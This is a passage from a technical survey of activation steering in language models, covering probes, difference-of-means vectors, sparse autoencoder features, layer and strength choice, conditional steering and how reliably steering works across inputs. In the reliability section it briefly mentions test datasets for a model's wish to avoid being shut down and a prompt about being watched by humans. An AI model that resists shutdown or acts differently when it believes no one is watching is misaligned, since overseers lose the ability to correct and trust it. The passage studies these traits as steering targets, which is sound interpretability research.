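A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property from activations. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used probes to choose where to steer LLaMA-7B towards true answers. They made 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, each labelled true or false, and trained one linear probe for each attention head. Many probes did no better than guessing, but the best reached 83.3 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs.

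They selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted the output $x$ of each one:

$$x' = x + \alpha \sigma \theta$$

Here $\theta$ is a direction for that head and $\sigma$ is how much the head's output normally varies along it. $\theta$ can be either the probe's weights or the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers. The method's main results use the difference of means, although people often describe it as steering with probes.

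Li and colleagues compared the options on questions they had not used to find the directions. The score multiplies the rate of truthful answers by the rate of informative ones, because a model could otherwise do well by always declining to comment. Contrast-consistent search finds a direction without truth labels by requiring that a statement and its negation receive consistent probabilities.

| Direction | Score |
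|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5 |
| Random | 31.2 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 33.4 |
| Probe weights | 34.8 |
| Difference of means | 42.3 |

In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, steering raised the score from 32.5 to 65.1.

The worked example shows how a probe and a difference of means can disagree. The first entry is enough to separate formal from casual texts, and the two closest texts, (2, 1) and (1, 1), differ only in that entry. The widest-margin classifier is therefore (1, 0), which ignores the second entry even though the average formal text has less of it. In practice, activations have thousands of entries and researchers usually have fewer texts than that, so many directions separate the texts perfectly. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that logistic regression, a common type of probe, then tends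 towards the widest-margin direction as the penalty on large weights shrinks.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder finds many directions at once, before anyone has chosen a behaviour. It approximates an activation as

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, and most of the amounts $f_i(h)$ are zero for any given input. The researcher looks for a feature whose amount is high on texts about the topic or behaviour of interest. Steering then means adding a multiple of $d_i$, or fixing $f_i$ at a chosen value.

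Anthropic gave the best-known demonstration in May 2024. It had trained sparse autoencoders, the largest with about 34 million features, on the middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and found a feature that became active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge or an image showed it. When researchers fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal value and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge. For about a day, the public could talk to a version of the model with the feature turned up, which brought the bridge into answers on unrelated subjects. This showed that a feature found without contrast pairs can have a strong effect on a large commercial model. But it concerned one striking feature out of millions, and a concrete topic is easier to recognise in text than a trait such as honesty.

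This approach requires training the autoencoder and choosing a feature instead of writing pairs. Wehner and colleagues note that it needs far more text than the other methods, partly because the autoencoder learns so many features. There may also be no single feature that matches the behaviour. For example, formality might be spread over several features, such as one for polite requests and another for legal language.

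### Vectors trained on outputs

One can also leave the model's activations on example texts aside and search for a vector that produces the right output. If $x$ is a request and $y_+$ is a formal reply, gradient descent adjusts $v$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_+)} \log P_v(y_+ \mid x)$$

where $P_v$ is the model's prediction with $v$ added to its activations. The weights stay frozen. ROME finds its new value by a similar search, but for a single fact and at one token. Vectors fitted to a single text tend to fail on others, as Wehner and colleagues report, so the usual practice is to train one vector on many requests together.

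Preference-trained variants also use a casual reply $y_-$ and reward the gap

$$\log P_v(y_+ \mid x) - \log P_v(y_- \mid x)$$

This focuses training on the difference between the two replies, whereas the first loss also rewards whatever makes the reply likely in general. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) trains a small function that changes the activations, so the change can depend on the input. One version, ReFT-r1, jointly trains a direction to detect a concept and to steer towards it.

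Training a direction on outputs optimises directly for the effect the operator wants. But it gives weaker evidence about how the model represents formality, because the search may find any direction that makes formal words likely. Wang and Veitch found that optimised edits can work at randomly chosen locations, which is a reason for the same caution.

A developer can also train a second network to turn a description, such as "reply in formal English", into a steering vector. The training uses many behaviours that have both descriptions and example texts. The network can then produce a vector for a new behaviour from its description alone, but there is little reason to trust that vector if the description is unlike those in training.

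### What else enters the vector

Averaging removes differences that vary at random between pairs but preserves every consistent difference. If the formal texts are also longer, $v$ contains a component for length.

Multiple-choice pairs show how this works. Let $g$ be the difference between the activations for the letters A and B, and let A be the answer with the behaviour in a share $q$ of the pairs. The letters then contribute

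$$q\,g - (1 - q)\,g = (2q - 1)\,g$$

to the difference of means. The contribution cancels if $q$ is exactly one half. If A is the answer in 60 of 100 pairs, a fifth of $g$ remains, and the vector makes the letter A more likely whatever the question. Held-out questions with the same imbalance would not reveal the fault and would even make the vector look better. Randomising the letters, as Wehner and colleagues advise, gets $q$ close to one half, but assigning each letter to exactly half of the pairs is safer.

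Panickssery and colleagues checked for such problems by plotting the activations along their first two principal components. The activations always separated by answer letter, A or B. They separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers, and for refusal in the 7B model this separation appeared suddenly at layer 10. A vector taken from an earlier layer would probably have captured little beyond the letter.

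Other confounds are harder to remove. Researchers often use a language model to write the pairs, and Wehner and colleagues warn that its biases and errors can enter the data. For example, if the model began most sycophantic replies with "Great question!", the vector could stand mainly for that phrase. Other confounds are part of the behaviour in real texts. Formal English has longer words, so pairs matched for word length would no longer represent it well.

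### Why a good detector may steer badly

Even with perfect pairs, the direction that best detects a behaviour may not be the one that best changes it. Suppose that formal and casual texts differ on average by (1, 0), and that within each group both entries have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best linear detector is then proportional to (1, −0.9). It subtracts most of the second entry because the second entry helps predict the noise in the first. Used as a steering vector, (1, −0.9) would change the second entry almost as much as the first, although formal and casual texts do not differ there on average.

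Sadeghi and Becker tested this with a family of directions that runs from a detector to the difference of means $\Delta\mu$:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

The matrix $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary within each group. When $\lambda$ is small, $w_\lambda$ corrects strongly for this variation, as the detector in the example does. As $\lambda$ grows, $w_\lambda$ approaches $\Delta\mu$.

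Li and colleagues chose the best strength for each direction separately. At those strengths, the difference of means changed the model's predictions on ordinary text more than the probe's weights did, so its better score could have come partly from stronger steering. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that changed predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. They tested three models from different families on both truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was.

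The difference of means is not always the best steering vector. For sentiment, a direction between the two ends steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly. This gain shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for detection and steering, so it may have depended on the data.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain a direction's effect through the layers above it. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into changes in the scores of all possible next tokens, and let $r$ mark the tokens that express the concept. A small step along $v$ changes the total probability of those tokens by approximately

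$$\sigma(Jv)\;\sigma(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}(r, Jv)$$

where the standard deviations $\sigma$ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, is small if later layers barely respond to $v$. The second, responsiveness, is small if words for the concept are very unlikely in the context, or already almost certain. The third, alignment, is negative if the step favours the wrong words, in which case adding the vector suppresses the concept. A vector can therefore separate two kinds of text perfectly and still have no effect, because the accuracy of a detector enters none of the three factors.

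In the four models Shafran and Geva tested, most of the sensitivity at a given activation lay in a few dozen of several thousand directions, and these varied with the context. Differences of means had 26 per cent more capacity than probes and 90 per cent more than random directions. When they trained probes only within the sensitive directions, the median steering effect rose by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by only 3 per cent. They measured a concept by the words that express it, which suits topics better than behaviours such as corrigibility.

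### Controls

A steering result means little until the researcher has tried a random vector of the same magnitude at the same place. Turner and colleagues did this with their anger vector. The random vector changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did, but the text still looked much like ordinary text. A large change in these probabilities therefore does not show that a direction stands for anything. Random vectors are also a weak control for confounds. A vector meant to capture formality might instead capture text length, and it would still beat a random vector. A vector built from long and short casual texts would be a better comparison.

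Researchers can shuffle the labels to test whether the direction carries any information about the behaviour. They assign "formal" and "casual" to the texts at random, recompute the direction, and repeat this many times. They then check that the direction from the true labels detects formality in held-out texts better than the directions from shuffled labels do. The test is necessary because, with few texts and thousands of entries in each activation vector, some direction will separate almost any two groups.

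A statistically significant validation score does not show that a direction affects a model's behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied capitulation, a model's tendency to give way and change its answer, in eight models, and removed a direction for it from the activations of three. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the direction scored 0.632, clearly better than with shuffled labels, but removing it had no effect. Removing a direction that scored 0.710 in another model had no effect either. In the third model, removing a direction that scored 0.778 reduced changes of answer by 4.8 percentage points. Three cases are too few to establish how high a score needs to be.

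The held-out test should also include a different format. Panickssery and colleagues built vectors from multiple-choice questions, then had GPT-4 rate Llama 2 7B Chat's free-form answers for each behaviour on a nominal scale of 1 to 10. Adding the corrigibility vector raised the average from 2.82 to 4.70. The refusal vector had no measurable effect on free-form answers, with averages of 4.60 when it was subtracted, 4.62 without it and 4.62 when it was added. Li and colleagues applied their truthfulness directions, unadjusted, to other question sets. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, but only from 89.6 to 91.1 per cent on TriviaQA's quiz questions.

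Zou and colleagues also recommend removal and restoration tests like those used to locate facts. The removal test takes the direction out of the activations, while the restoration test takes out the whole concept and puts back only this direction. Adding a vector cannot replace these tests, because it may change a model's behaviour even if the model hardly uses that direction otherwise.

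## Applying a direction: place, strength and condition

Someone who has found a direction for formality still has to choose which layer and tokens to apply it to, how to change the activations there, how strong to make the change, and whether to make it for every input. The same direction can work well with some choices and fail with others.

### Choosing a layer

Researchers usually choose a layer by computing a separate vector at every layer, steering with it there, and measuring the behaviour on validation questions not used to build the vector. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) did this for seven behaviours in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best layers were 35 to 52 per cent of the way through Mistral 7B and two Llama models but 63 to 70 per cent of the way through Qwen2.5 7B, so a layer that works in one model is a poor guide to another.

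Such sweeps are slow, because every layer has to be combined with several strengths. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, needed 110 runs to test 22 layers at five strengths for a single behaviour in one model. They propose a shortcut that uses only the activations from which the vector was built. It projects them onto $v$ and measures how well the two groups separate:

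$$d' = \frac{|\text{mean}_+ - \text{mean}_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{var}_+ + \text{var}_-)}}$$

In the earlier example, with $v = (2, -1)$, the formal texts score 3 and 7, and the casual texts score 1 and −1. The formal scores have mean 5 and variance 4, and the casual scores have mean 0 and variance 1, so $d' = 5/\sqrt{2.5} \approx 3.2$.

Testing only the three layers with the highest $d'$ took 15 runs. On multiple-choice questions, this shortcut recovered a median of 97 per cent of the improvement from the full sweep. On free text, the median was 90 to 100 per cent, depending on which tokens the researchers took the vector from. The shortcut can miss the best layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the share of answers showing hallucination from 36 per cent to 66 per cent with the shortcut, but to 80 per cent with the full sweep.

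This is consistent with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best detector is rarely the best steering vector, because they compared different directions at the same layer, whereas $d'$ is used to compare the same kind of direction across layers.

*Where to Steer* (2026) trains a predictor to choose the steering layer for each input. Other methods steer at several layers at once and need a smaller strength at each, because the additions accumulate in the residual stream.

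### Choosing the tokens

The program can steer the tokens of the prompt, the tokens the model writes, or both. Even one steered token can influence a whole reply through attention. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) steers only the first few positions, and in the extreme case only the last token of the prompt. Steering every token can be more effective, but Wehner and colleagues note that it affects the model's general abilities more.

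The strength has to suit the number of tokens being steered, so a published strength is of little use without the token positions it applies to. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used strengths of up to 50 on a Gemma model when steering only the last prompt token, but up to 5 for all prompt tokens and up to 3 for all prompt and output tokens.

For a style such as formality, it makes sense to steer only the reply, so that the model processes the question as usual. In tests on personality traits, Heyman and Vandeputte (*Steer Like the LLM*, 2026) found no substantial difference between steering only the reply and steering both the question and the reply.

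### Adding, removing, clamping and rotating

Suppose the activation is $h = (0, 2)$ and the direction for formality is $v = (2, -1)$. Adding the direction at strength $\alpha = 1$ gives $h' = h + \alpha v = (0, 2) + (2, -1) = (2, 1)$.

Another operation removes the part of the activation that lies along $v$:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

Here $h \cdot v = -2$ and $v \cdot v = 5$, so the program subtracts $-0.4$ times $v$. The result is $(0, 2) + 0.4\,(2, -1) = (0.8, 1.6)$, whose dot product with $v$ is zero.

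A score of zero is not necessarily neutral. In the example, casual texts average 0 along $v$ and formal ones average 5, so removing the direction sets every activation's score to that of an average casual text. The activation in the example started at −2, so removing the direction made it more formal.

Clamping lets the operator choose the level. To give the activation a score of $c$ along $v$, the program computes

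$$h' = h + \frac{c - h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

Setting $c = 5$, the formal average, gives $(2.8, 0.6)$, and setting $c = 0$ is the same as removal. Adding moves every activation by the same amount, even one that is already very formal, whereas clamping gives them all the same score. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) combines the two by adding a vector and then keeping the score within a fixed range.

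These operations all change the length of the activation. Rotation keeps it:

$$h' = \lVert h \rVert \left(\gamma s + \sqrt{1 - \gamma^2}\; u\right)$$

Here $s$ is $v$ scaled to length 1, $u$ is what remains of $h$ after removal, also scaled to length 1, and $\gamma$ is the target cosine of the angle between the new activation and $v$. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the result is about $(1.79, 0.89)$. It points the same way as $(2, 1)$, the result of adding, which has length 2.24, but it keeps the original length of 2.

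*Angular Steering* (2025) argues for rotating activations because the right strength for adding a direction depends on the activations' length, which tends to grow from layer to layer. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested on seven models whether concepts lie in the direction of activations or in their length. Classifiers recognised truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity about as well when all activations had the same length as when their lengths varied, and hardly better than chance from length alone. The concepts therefore lie mainly in the direction.

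However, lengthening the activation sometimes gave better fluency than keeping its length fixed. After a strong rotation ($\gamma = 0.7$), making the activation 20 per cent longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed task scores by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector has more room for other information. A simpler explanation may be that later layers rescale their input, so the extra length mainly makes what they add smaller relative to the activation. The experiments steered at only one layer, three quarters of the way through each model.

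### Calibrating the strength

Because activations differ in length between layers and models, the same $\alpha$ can be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another. Researchers therefore often express strength relative to the typical length $r$ of an activation at that layer:

$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert v \rVert}{r}$$

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests relative strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, as fractions of each activation's length. Adding $(2, -1)$ to $(0, 2)$ has a relative strength of about 1.1, so the example shows a very strong intervention.

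In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau derive how the effects grow with $\alpha$ in a simplified model where each concept is a set of words. The probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve. The error in predicting ordinary text rises near zero as

$$\Delta \text{CE}(\alpha) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} V \alpha^2$$

where $V$ measures how unevenly one unit of the vector changes the scores of possible next tokens. Halving a small strength therefore cuts the damage to about a quarter, while it usually costs much less of the intended effect. At very large strengths, the prediction no longer depends on the prompt at all.

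Experiments on eleven language models mostly agreed with these curves. The S-shape sometimes broke down because punctuation became the most likely output before words for the concept did.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the strength that expresses the concept most while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. To steer towards formality, for example, a researcher could generate replies to validation prompts at several strengths and score each reply for formality and fluency. The fluency score is needed because a reply that just repeats "Yours sincerely" would score well on formality alone. The researcher should then test the chosen strength once on new prompts, without further tuning, because the best result of a sweep is usually partly due to luck.

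### A published sweep

Raj followed such a procedure, with benchmark scores in place of fluency. For each model and behaviour, Raj chose the layer that allowed the largest changes in both directions on validation questions. Raj then tried strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 and kept the one that changed the behaviour most without lowering the score on any of three benchmarks by more than a set limit. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, school science and everyday reasoning. Raj judged each loss by the pessimistic end of its 95 per cent confidence interval.

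Four models, seven behaviours and two directions made 56 cases. If no strength met the limit, the model stayed unsteered. Raj tested the chosen settings on new questions. A setting passed if it still changed the behaviour and kept all three benchmarks within the same limit.

| Allowed loss | Cases steered | Passed on new questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
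| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The effect on behaviour was nearly the same on new questions. Across all chosen settings, the probability of the intended answer shifted by 12.5 percentage points on the validation questions and 12.4 on the new ones. With the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, but 15 failed on the benchmarks.

Not all of those failures show real damage. Each benchmark had at most 1,500 new questions, so the confidence interval can reach below −1 point even when performance hasn't changed. The selection rule also tends to pick settings near the limit, some of which met it by luck the first time. The pass rate rises with the limit partly because the final test becomes easier, so the table does not show that stronger steering is safer. Raj fixed the layer before looking at the benchmarks, so another layer might have offered a better trade-off.

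### Steering only under a condition

An operator may want formal replies to customers' letters and ordinary ones to everything else. Conditional steering uses a second measurement, called a gate, to decide whether to intervene and how strongly:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(h)\, v$$

In the form given in *GAPS* (2026), $g(h)$ lies between 0 and 1. Plain steering is the case where it always equals 1.

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced an on/off gate to keep a refusal vector from making the model refuse every request. The gate uses a condition vector, which represents the kind of prompt that should trigger steering. According to *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), the program computes the cosine similarity between the current activation and this vector, and steers if the similarity exceeds a threshold. For the customers' letters, the condition vector would come from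 comparing such letters with other requests, and the steering vector from comparing formal replies with casual ones.

The operator now also has to choose the layer at which to check the condition, the similarity threshold, and whether similarity above or below that threshold triggers steering. The results depend heavily on these settings. The method may fail because the gate misclassifies the prompt, or because the steering vector doesn't produce the behaviour even when the gate is right.

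Other rules vary the strength. Adaptive Activation Steering, described in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steers harder when a probe finds less of the desired behaviour in the activation. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) similarly reduces the strength when the activation already agrees with the desired behaviour. It also weakens or switches off steering for prompts unlike those used to build the direction, where there is little evidence that the direction means the same thing.

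Clamping in one direction only is another form of conditional steering. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a direction that separates a chat model's usual assistant persona from other characters it can play, scaled to length 1. The program computes

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

which raises the score to the threshold $\tau$ if it has fallen below it and otherwise changes nothing. To set $\tau$, the researchers looked at the scores of 912,000 responses, some in the assistant persona and some in other roles. Of the four percentiles they tried, the 25th gave the best balance between preventing harmful answers and keeping benchmark scores. They had to clamp several layers together to get a useful effect, and settled on 8 of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

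### Strength that varies from token to token

Heyman and Vandeputte derived a gate from what prompting does to a model's activations. They ran the model on the same reply twice, once after a prompt that asked for a trait and once after the plain prompt, and subtracted the activations token by token. The differences were large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas plain steering shifts the activations by the same amount at every token.

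They therefore let the strength depend on the activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)\, z$$

Here $z$ is the steering vector and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so tokens that poorly match $w$ receive no steering. The parameters $w$, $b$ and $z$ were trained to reproduce the activations of the prompted model, using only replies in which the prompt had worked.

The table shows how strongly replies expressed three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) on a scale of 0 to 100. To make the comparison fair, the researchers adjusted $\alpha$ until each method's replies scored 80 out of 100 for coherence. All three methods steer at one layer.

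| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant strength, difference of means | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Constant strength, trained vector | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| Token-dependent strength, trained | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |

The middle row separates the effects of the two changes. In the Llama models, most of the improvement over the difference of means came from training the vector, and the gate added another 10 to 12 points. In Qwen, only the gate helped. When Heyman and Vandeputte steered at every layer, constant and token-dependent strength both scored above 96 in all three models. They infer that later layers can redistribute constant steering to the right tokens.

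The gate made a larger difference to formatting instructions. Four models followed 11 to 19 per cent of these instructions under single-layer steering with a constant strength, and 55 to 66 per cent under token-dependent steering. Both methods used $\alpha = 1$ in this comparison, so a better-tuned constant strength might have narrowed the gap.

### A rank-one edit is a gated steering vector

ROME's update to a weight matrix has the same form as gated steering. Let $k$ be the stored key, and let $\delta$ be the difference between the new value and the matrix's old output for that key. For any key $x$, the edited matrix returns

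$$W'x = Wx + g(x)\,\delta, \qquad g(x) = \frac{(C^{-1}k) \cdot x}{(C^{-1}k) \cdot k}$$

The gate $g$ equals 1 for the stored key and is smaller for keys that match it less well. Because the MLP's output is added directly to the residual stream, the edit adds the fixed vector $\delta$ to the stream with strength $g(x)$. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) similarly describes a rank-one update in an image generator as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. Plain steering has no such weight, and *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that it is equivalent to changing a layer's bias, a constant that the layer adds whatever its input.

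In the earlier editing example, $\delta$ was $(2, 0)$ and $C^{-1}k$ was $(0.25, 1)$. The table compares the resulting gate with plain steering by the same vector.

| Key | Times in the sample | Strength after the edit | Strength under plain steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the stored key | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

Over the five sampled keys, the squared strengths add up to 0.8 for the edit and 5 for plain steering. 0.8 is the smallest sum that satisfies ROME's condition.

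An edit about the Space Needle therefore has little effect on most text, since few tokens in ordinary text produce a key like the Space Needle's. Plain steering has a broader effect because it adds the full vector at every token the program steers, whatever the text is about. ROME's gate has no threshold, unlike the gates in conditional steering, so a key that matches poorly still adds a little of $\delta$, and a key that points the opposite way subtracts some of it.

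Whether an intervention is narrow or broad depends on its gate, not on whether it changes weights or activations. Wehner and colleagues describe a weight edit that permanently stops a layer from writing along a direction $v$ of length 1:

$$W' = W - v v^T W$$

This update also has rank one, but its gate is $v \cdot Wx$, the amount the layer would otherwise have written along $v$, so it acts on every input for which that amount is nonzero. *Steer2Edit* (2026) turns steering vectors into rank-one edits with a separate input direction, which determines how strongly the edit responds to each input.

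A batch of edits computed with MEMIT is a sum of such gated vectors, one for each fact.

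## How reliably steering works across inputs and models

Most published steering results are averages over many test questions, and an average can hide questions on which the vector had the opposite of the intended effect. If a vector raises the score for the target behaviour by 3 on two questions and lowers it by 3 on another, the average effect is +1. This matters when a model is in use, because each user sees only the effect on their own question.

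### Forty behaviours, one question at a time

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of how much the effect of steering varies between inputs. The researchers used 40 datasets, most of them multiple-choice questions that a language model had written to test other models' traits. These traits include religious and political views, personality traits and a wish to avoid being shut down. For each dataset, the researchers computed a difference of means from 40 per cent of the questions and tested it on another 50 per cent, in both Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

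They measured the model's inclination towards the behaviour by

$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-)$$

where $y_+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour and $y_-$ the one that doesn't. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds of the first answer against the second by about 2.7. The researchers steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to $m$. They call its slope steerability. A negative slope for a question means that the vector works backwards there.

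For every behaviour, the slopes varied widely between questions and some were negative. In several datasets, nearly half were negative. The vector for accepting neutral changes to the model's goals had one of the better distributions, with a single peak around a high median. For preferring immediate rewards, the slopes fell into two clusters, which could not be seen from the average effect that Panickssery and colleagues reported.

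A poor choice of layer does not explain the failures. Tan and colleagues repeated the search for the best layer on the datasets where steering worked worst, and they almost always found the same layer.

A random vector would push about half of the questions the wrong way, so by this measure the worst vectors are no better than chance. However, the measure is crude because it counts a tiny push in the wrong direction the same as a large one, and it counts a question as reversed even if the model's answer doesn't change.

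### The part played by the answer format

Many of the questions ask whether the model would say a certain sentence, with "Yes" and "No" as options A and B in either order. Tan and colleagues balanced all the combinations in the training data, which should cancel the letters' contribution to the vector. Even so, the vectors worked much better with some combinations than others. The vector for accepting neutral goal changes was more effective when the matching answer was B, and one for self-awareness when it was A. Across datasets, steering towards "Yes" tended to be easier than steering towards "No", but neither letter was generally easier to steer towards.

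A bias of this kind can produce both the clusters and the reversed effects. Suppose a vector raises $m$ by $b$ through the behaviour itself and also favours the letter A by $\delta$. Its effect is $b + \delta$ when A is the matching answer and $b - \delta$ when B is. With $b = 1$ and $\delta = 1.5$, the effects are 2.5 and −0.5. If each letter is the matching answer on half of the questions, the average effect is 1, but the vector lowers $m$ on every question where B matches.

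A vector built from balanced pairs can still favour one letter, perhaps because the letters contribute unequally to the two kinds of pair and so do not cancel, or because later layers turn a neutral vector into a preference for one letter. Tan and colleagues do not establish the cause. The answer format explains much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remains unexplained.

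### Transfer to new prompts

Operators will usually apply a steering vector under prompts that differ from those used to build it. Tan and colleagues simulated this by adding an instruction to the user's message or to the system prompt, the instructions a chat model receives before a conversation. For example, they used "You believe you are being watched by humans." to discourage the model from believing that no human is watching. In the hardest cases, they built the vector under a system prompt that encouraged a behaviour and applied the vector with a user message that discouraged that behaviour, or the reverse.

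Vectors that worked well under the original prompt mostly worked under the new ones too. The correlation between the two was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, although steering was weaker on average under the new prompts. To separate poor transfer from a prompt that is simply hard to steer under, the researchers also computed

$$s_{rel} = \frac{\text{slope of the transferred vector}}{\text{slope of a vector built for the new prompt}}$$

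This ratio tended to be higher when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. Tan and colleagues consider this a problem because people mostly want to steer a model towards something it would not normally do. But the correlation between the ratio and the gap in behaviour was only −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen, so the gap does not reliably predict the ratio in any single case. The added instructions were also short and all concerned the target behaviour, so the test provides little evidence about long conversations or changes of subject.

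### Seven kinds of training prompt

The vectors may have been unreliable because the training prompts evoked the behaviour too weakly. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 36 datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat. The two texts in each training pair could differ in the answer at the end, in an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and in five worked examples of doing so. At least one of these had to differ, which allows seven combinations. The researchers made each vector from 250 training questions and tested it on 500 others, which were always in the same format.

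All seven kinds of prompt gave vectors that worked on average, and none was clearly the best. But they also moved 29 to 43 per cent of questions the wrong way, depending on the prompt. This share varied more between behaviours, from 3 to 50 per cent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends the study, reports that steering raised $m$ by an average of 2.12 to 3.15 for the six most steerable behaviours, which multiplies the odds by roughly 8 to 23. For these behaviours, 9.5 to 22.5 per cent of questions moved the wrong way, compared with about half for the six least steerable. With some prompts, the average effect on the least steerable six was negative.

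Vectors for the same behaviour made from different kinds of prompt often differed considerably, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Yet a behaviour that was hard to steer with one vector was usually hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that reliability depends mainly on how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training prompts probably can't fix unreliable steering.

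That conclusion holds better for whole behaviours than for single questions. When vectors were built from different kinds of prompt, the questions they steered well overlapped much less, and for some pairs of prompt types the correlation was negative. The way a researcher builds a vector therefore partly determines which inputs go wrong, even if it doesn't change how many do. The comparison may also favour vectors built from texts that end in an answer, because the test questions had the same format.

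### Why agreement among the pairs matters

Braun and colleagues found that the training activations give some warning of an unreliable vector. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the two activations in pair $i$. The steering vector $v$ is the average of these differences, and their agreement with it is

$$\bar{c} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\Delta_i \cdot v}{\lVert \Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

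the average cosine of the angle between each difference and the vector. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer reversed questions.

Suppose three pairs give the differences (3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, 0). Their average is $v = (1, 0)$. The first two differences each have a cosine of 0.95 with $v$, and the third, which points the opposite way, has a cosine of −1. The mean of these cosines gives an agreement of 0.30. Steering adds the same $v$ to every activation. If its effect on each question is proportional to $\Delta_i \cdot v$, the effects are 3, 3 and −3, as in the example at the start of this section, so steering moves the third question in the wrong direction.

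Disagreement also makes the vector short. The three differences are each about 3 long, but they partly cancel, so $v$ has length 1. If all differences have the same length $\ell$, the agreement is exactly $\lVert v\rVert/\ell$, since the average of $\Delta_i \cdot v$ is $v \cdot v$. Braun's thesis reports the inverse of this ratio. It was about 2 for the most steerable behaviours, which corresponds to an agreement of roughly 0.5, and more than 4 for the least steerable, which corresponds to less than 0.25. Even for the most steerable behaviours, a typical difference points about 60 degrees away from the vector.

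The separation index $d'$, which Hundia and colleagues used to choose a layer, also predicts reliability. The two groups of activations hardly overlap along $v$ for the most steerable behaviours but overlap heavily for the least steerable, so adding $v$ in those cases moves many activations to a region typical of neither answer.

### How far to trust the predictors

Steering strength may explain some of the link between agreement and effect size. Braun and colleagues added each vector at its natural length, so behaviours with low agreement received shorter vectors and were steered less strongly. This can't easily explain the reversed questions, because shortening a vector weakens its effects without changing their sign, at least at moderate strengths. The share of reversed questions is therefore better evidence for the geometric explanation than the link with effect size.

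High agreement does not guarantee a reliable vector either. In Braun's thesis, adding instructions or examples to the training prompts made the differences agree much more closely. With some of these prompts, ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as the full set, but the resulting vectors were no more reliable. This is probably because every pair then contains the same two instructions, and the difference between those texts enters every $\Delta_i$ whether or not it represents the behaviour. Agreement can help to compare behaviours when the prompts have the same form, but it is not a sound basis for choosing between forms of prompt.

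Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, repeated the analysis on six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their 38 datasets covered personas, truthfulness and safety. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_-)}$$

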